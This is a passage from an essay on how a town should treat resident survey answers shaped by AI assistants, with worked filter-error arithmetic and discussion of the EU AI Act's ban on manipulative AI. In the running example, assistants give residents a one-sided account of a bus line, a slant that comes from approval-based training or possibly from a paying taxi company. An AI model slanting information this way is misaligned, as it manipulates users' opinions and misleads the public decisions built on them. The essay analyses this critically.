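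A hiker who turns back because of a landslide loses the same route as one who turns back because an armed man is blocking the path, but only the second gives way to someone else's wrongdoing. Similarly, an injured man who loses interest in running has adapted to bad luck, while a woman who loses interest in a career because employers will not hire women has adapted to injustice. On Enoch's view, her preference is less autonomous for that reason.

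This approach suits liberals because it does not require a view about whether a career is better than a life at home. It does require a theory of justice, but liberals need one anyway to decide what a state may do. Khader's account, by contrast, requires some idea of flourishing. People disagree about justice, though, and it can be hard to say when injustice has caused a preference in the right way, as with Holt, who had a first child under unjust pressure and later wanted a second.

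By Enoch's test, Dan's opposition to the line may be non-autonomous if a taxi company paid for his assistant's slant. If the slant came from other users' ratings, someone would first have to show that the developers treated him unjustly.

Even a clear injustice would not settle what the town may do. Dan never had sovereignty over the bus line, in Enoch's sense of having the last word, but he had a share in the decision. If the town takes this share away because a taxi company deceived him, it adds a second harm to the one the company did him. The town would do better to help him reconsider.

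### Ten thousand answers

Whether discarding a manipulated preference protects a person's own judgment depends on what he would have thought without the manipulation. If Dan would have supported the line or had no opinion, counting his answer gives the taxi company an advantage it was not entitled to. Discarding the answer removes that advantage but does not give Dan the vote he would have cast. If he would have opposed the line anyway, discarding his answer excludes his own view because a machine promoted the same one.

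Suppose the town receives 10,000 answers, of which 9,500 are genuine, meaning that AI did not shape the preference. Of these, 4,940 support the bus line and 4,560 oppose it. The other 500 are AI-shaped, and all oppose it. The line therefore loses by 4,940 to 5,060, although most of the genuine answers support it.

The town then buys a filter that catches 80 per cent of the AI-shaped answers and wrongly removes 10 per cent of the genuine ones. It removes 400 AI-shaped answers, 494 genuine answers for the line and 456 genuine answers against it. The line now wins by 4,446 to 4,204. But 950 of the 1,350 people whose answers were removed, about seven in ten, had given genuine answers.

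That filter made mistakes at the same rate on both sides. Suppose instead that it wrongly removes 15 per cent of the genuine supporters and 5 per cent of the genuine opponents. The total number of mistakes rises only from 950 to 969, but the line loses again.

| What the town counts | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 4,940 | 5,060 | Line loses |
| Genuine answers only | 4,940 | 4,560 | Line wins |
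| After a filter with even mistakes | 4,446 | 4,204 | Line wins |
| After a filter with uneven mistakes | 4,199 | 4,432 | Line loses |

A filter could wrongly flag some groups more often than others. If it uses only the answers, it may detect AI-written text rather than AI-shaped preferences. For example, if bus users are more likely to be writing in a second language, more of them may ask an assistant to correct their grammar, and the filter will flag them even though the assistant had no effect on what they want.

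A modest imbalance in the filter's mistakes is enough to change the result. If the filter wrongly removes 5 per cent of opponents, the line loses once the filter also wrongly removes more than about 10.3 per cent of supporters. If the mistakes fell equally on both sides, the filter would have to remove about 74 per cent of all genuine answers before the line lost. The town can therefore learn very little from an overall accuracy figure about whether the filter will give the right result. The town needs separate error rates for supporters and opponents, and to measure those, it must already know which answers are genuine.

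Even a filter that removed every AI-shaped answer and no others could overturn a correct result. The line lost by 120 votes. If, without AI, more than 60 of the 500 people who sent AI-shaped answers would have supported the line, or more than 120 would not have answered, the original result was wrong. But if AI only made them surer of a view they would have held anyway, the result was correct, and removing their answers would reverse it.

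### Five things the town could do

Besides discarding suspect answers, the town could give them less weight, estimate what they would have been without the AI's influence, return them to the people who sent them, or try to prevent that influence.

| Response | Standard it needs | Who applies it | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the preference | A line between acceptable and unacceptable influence | Officials, or whoever built their filter | A resident loses her say |
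| Give it less weight | The same line, and a weight for each degree of suspicion | Officials | A resident counts for less than her neighbours |
| Estimate what it would have been | A baseline without the influence, and a model of the person | Analysts or an AI system | The town credits a resident with a view she never held |
| Return it with its history disclosed | A fair account of the influence | The resident | An unnecessary letter, or a letter that misleads |
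| Restrict the influence beforehand | A legal definition of harmful influence | Legislators, regulators and courts | A ban on useful help, or manipulation that goes unchecked |

Giving suspect answers less weight, as a compromise, makes the result depend on the weight chosen. If the filter's mistakes fall evenly and each flagged answer counts as half, the line wins by 4,693 to 4,632. If each counts as three quarters, it loses. The result changes at a weight of just over two thirds, and nobody could explain to the residents why a flagged person should count for 0.6 of a citizen and not 0.7. Evidence comes in degrees, so partial weights make more sense when officials are judging what would benefit people than when they are counting equal votes.

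Estimating what people would have wanted avoids silencing anyone. The simplest method is to assume that flagged residents would have divided like everyone else, in which case the line wins by about 5,140 to 4,860. But if the town assigned each of them a side at random in that proportion, about 475 of the 950 wrongly flagged people would end up on the side they opposed. A better model, which might use each person's old messages, would make fewer mistakes. Each mistake would still be worse than a filter's, because moving a person to the other side changes the margin by two votes, whereas removing her changes it by one. Berlin's warning also fits this response best, because the town would be telling Dan that he supports the bus even though he says he doesn't.

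Returning the preference means writing to Dan to explain that many assistants gave a one-sided account of the line, giving him the passenger numbers and costs they left out, and asking whether he wants to keep, change or withdraw his answer. The final judgment is then his. Suppose everyone the filter wrongly flagged confirms their answer. The line wins if more than 120 of the 400 AI-shaped opponents withdraw, or if more than 60 change sides. If all 400 read the facts and keep their answers, the line loses, and the town has a much better reason to accept the result.

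This response has its own risks. People may defend an answer simply because they have already given it, or reject everything an assistant told them once they hear that it was biased. The letter's wording can also influence them, so the town should not write it alone. Supporters and opponents could each check it for fairness. If the town treats silence as withdrawal, anyone too busy or offended to reply loses their say, just as they would if the town had discarded their answer.

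Sending the letter to all 10,000 people would be simpler. The town would need no filter, nobody would feel accused, and the letter would also reach the 100 AI-shaped opponents whom the filter missed. The town could also invite people to a meeting. Goodin cites observers of village meetings in Thailand who found that people often voted differently on public works than they had said they would, because the community's interests came to matter more to them during the discussion. He calls this self-laundering, and it is easier to justify than laundering by officials because people do it to their own preferences.

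### The European ban on manipulative AI

The remaining response is to restrict the influence before anyone's preference changes. The European Union's AI Act does this in Article 5(1)(a), which Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes in part and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The ban covers selling, deploying or using an AI system if all of the following are true:

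- The system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. This means impairing their ability to make an informed decision so much that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

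The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They are not binding, and each case needs its own assessment, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the guidelines require a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

The guidelines take a position on several points that divide philosophers. Manipulation need not be hidden, since the ban also protects people who notice a technique but cannot resist it. It need not be intentional either, although a company can avoid the ban if the effect was incidental and the company took suitable precautions. The guidelines also extend the ban on subliminal techniques to those that affect how people form values and opinions. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, so a system may appeal to emotions if it is open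 about doing so and gives accurate information.

Dan's assistant probably falls outside the ban. Its slant arose from training on users' approval, so it is doubtful that the technique was purposefully manipulative. Harm would also be hard to establish, because the guidelines recognise physical, psychological and financial harm, and a mistaken opinion about a bus line is none of these. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly argues that political targeting could significantly affect citizens without causing significant harm. If the line closed, someone might miss hospital appointments, but a regulator would have to trace this harm back through the council's decision to what the assistant told residents. Many small changes in opinion could therefore decide a vote without any of them reaching the legal threshold for harm.

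The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists manipulation first among nine practices that the Act prohibits, and this ban took effect in February 2025. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that further bans, on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. Fines for breaching any part of Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. These are ceilings, and the actual fine depends on the case, according to Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines*.

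The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). In October, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) described draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years. Two days later, Euronews reported that the EU's AI rules faced their first enforcement test, over lab incidents (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). That case is unlikely to settle how much harm a change of opinion must cause before the manipulation ban applies.

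Restricting manipulators in advance is usually not paternalistic, because it stops one party from wronging another. It can become paternalistic if adults know that an assistant flatters them and want to use it anyway. Unlike a filter, it doesn't require an official to judge Dan's preference, but an error affects everyone. If regulators define manipulation too broadly, they may ban an assistant that helps thousands of people understand the town's budget. If they define it too narrowly, the town still faces the problem of its 10,000 answers.

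### Asking questions, refusing and revising

Developers could also build assistants that steer people less. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that people increasingly need AI to cope with the number of choices they face, but that an assistant that frames those choices may end up running their lives. He compares such assistants to nudges, which change what people choose without removing any option, as when an employer enrolls all staff in a pension plan unless they opt out.

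Sunstein argues that nudges are unavoidable. An employer, for example, must enrol people by default, leave them out by default, or force them to choose, and even the wording of a forced choice may favour one answer. Koralus replies that researchers have to work hard to find significant framing effects, and that people make many choices in much the same way however the options are presented. He also argues that a liberal government has to distinguish what it does from what it merely fails to prevent. A default that nobody designed, like the layout of many old cities, is different from one that a team of psychologists built to get a result.

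Koralus would rather have assistants ask questions, as Socrates did, so that people reach their own judgments. If Dan asked whether the bus line was wasteful, such an assistant might ask what he would count as waste, who he thinks uses the line, and what would change his mind. This could reveal that he had never seen the passenger numbers. But questions can steer people as effectively as statements. "How much more would you pay for empty buses?" contains no false claim but leaves little doubt about the expected answer. One check would be whether the assistant asks equally hard questions of people who support the line. Many users will also want an answer rather than a conversation, since they turned to the assistant to save time.

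Other proposals judge AI systems by what people remain able to do. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. Ruan would measure a system's value by how much it adds to people's lasting capabilities, compared with what would have happened without it, and would count their agency as part of that value. One could also count the ability to refuse an influence, and to revise a preference that came from it, among those capabilities. An assistant would then rate poorly if its users were delighted with it but could no longer turn down its suggestions or argue against them.

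Institutions can protect these abilities without deciding whose preferences are authentic. The town could let residents change their answers until the council votes, and make sure they can get information about the line from sources that do not all rely on the same assistant. It could also restore the bus for a year and then ask everyone again. Dan could compare what his assistant told him with how many people he sees on board, and Ana could find out whether she still dislikes buses now that she can catch one. A trial also influences preferences, because people may get used to having a bus. But if the residents still do not want the line after a year, the town can cancel it again.
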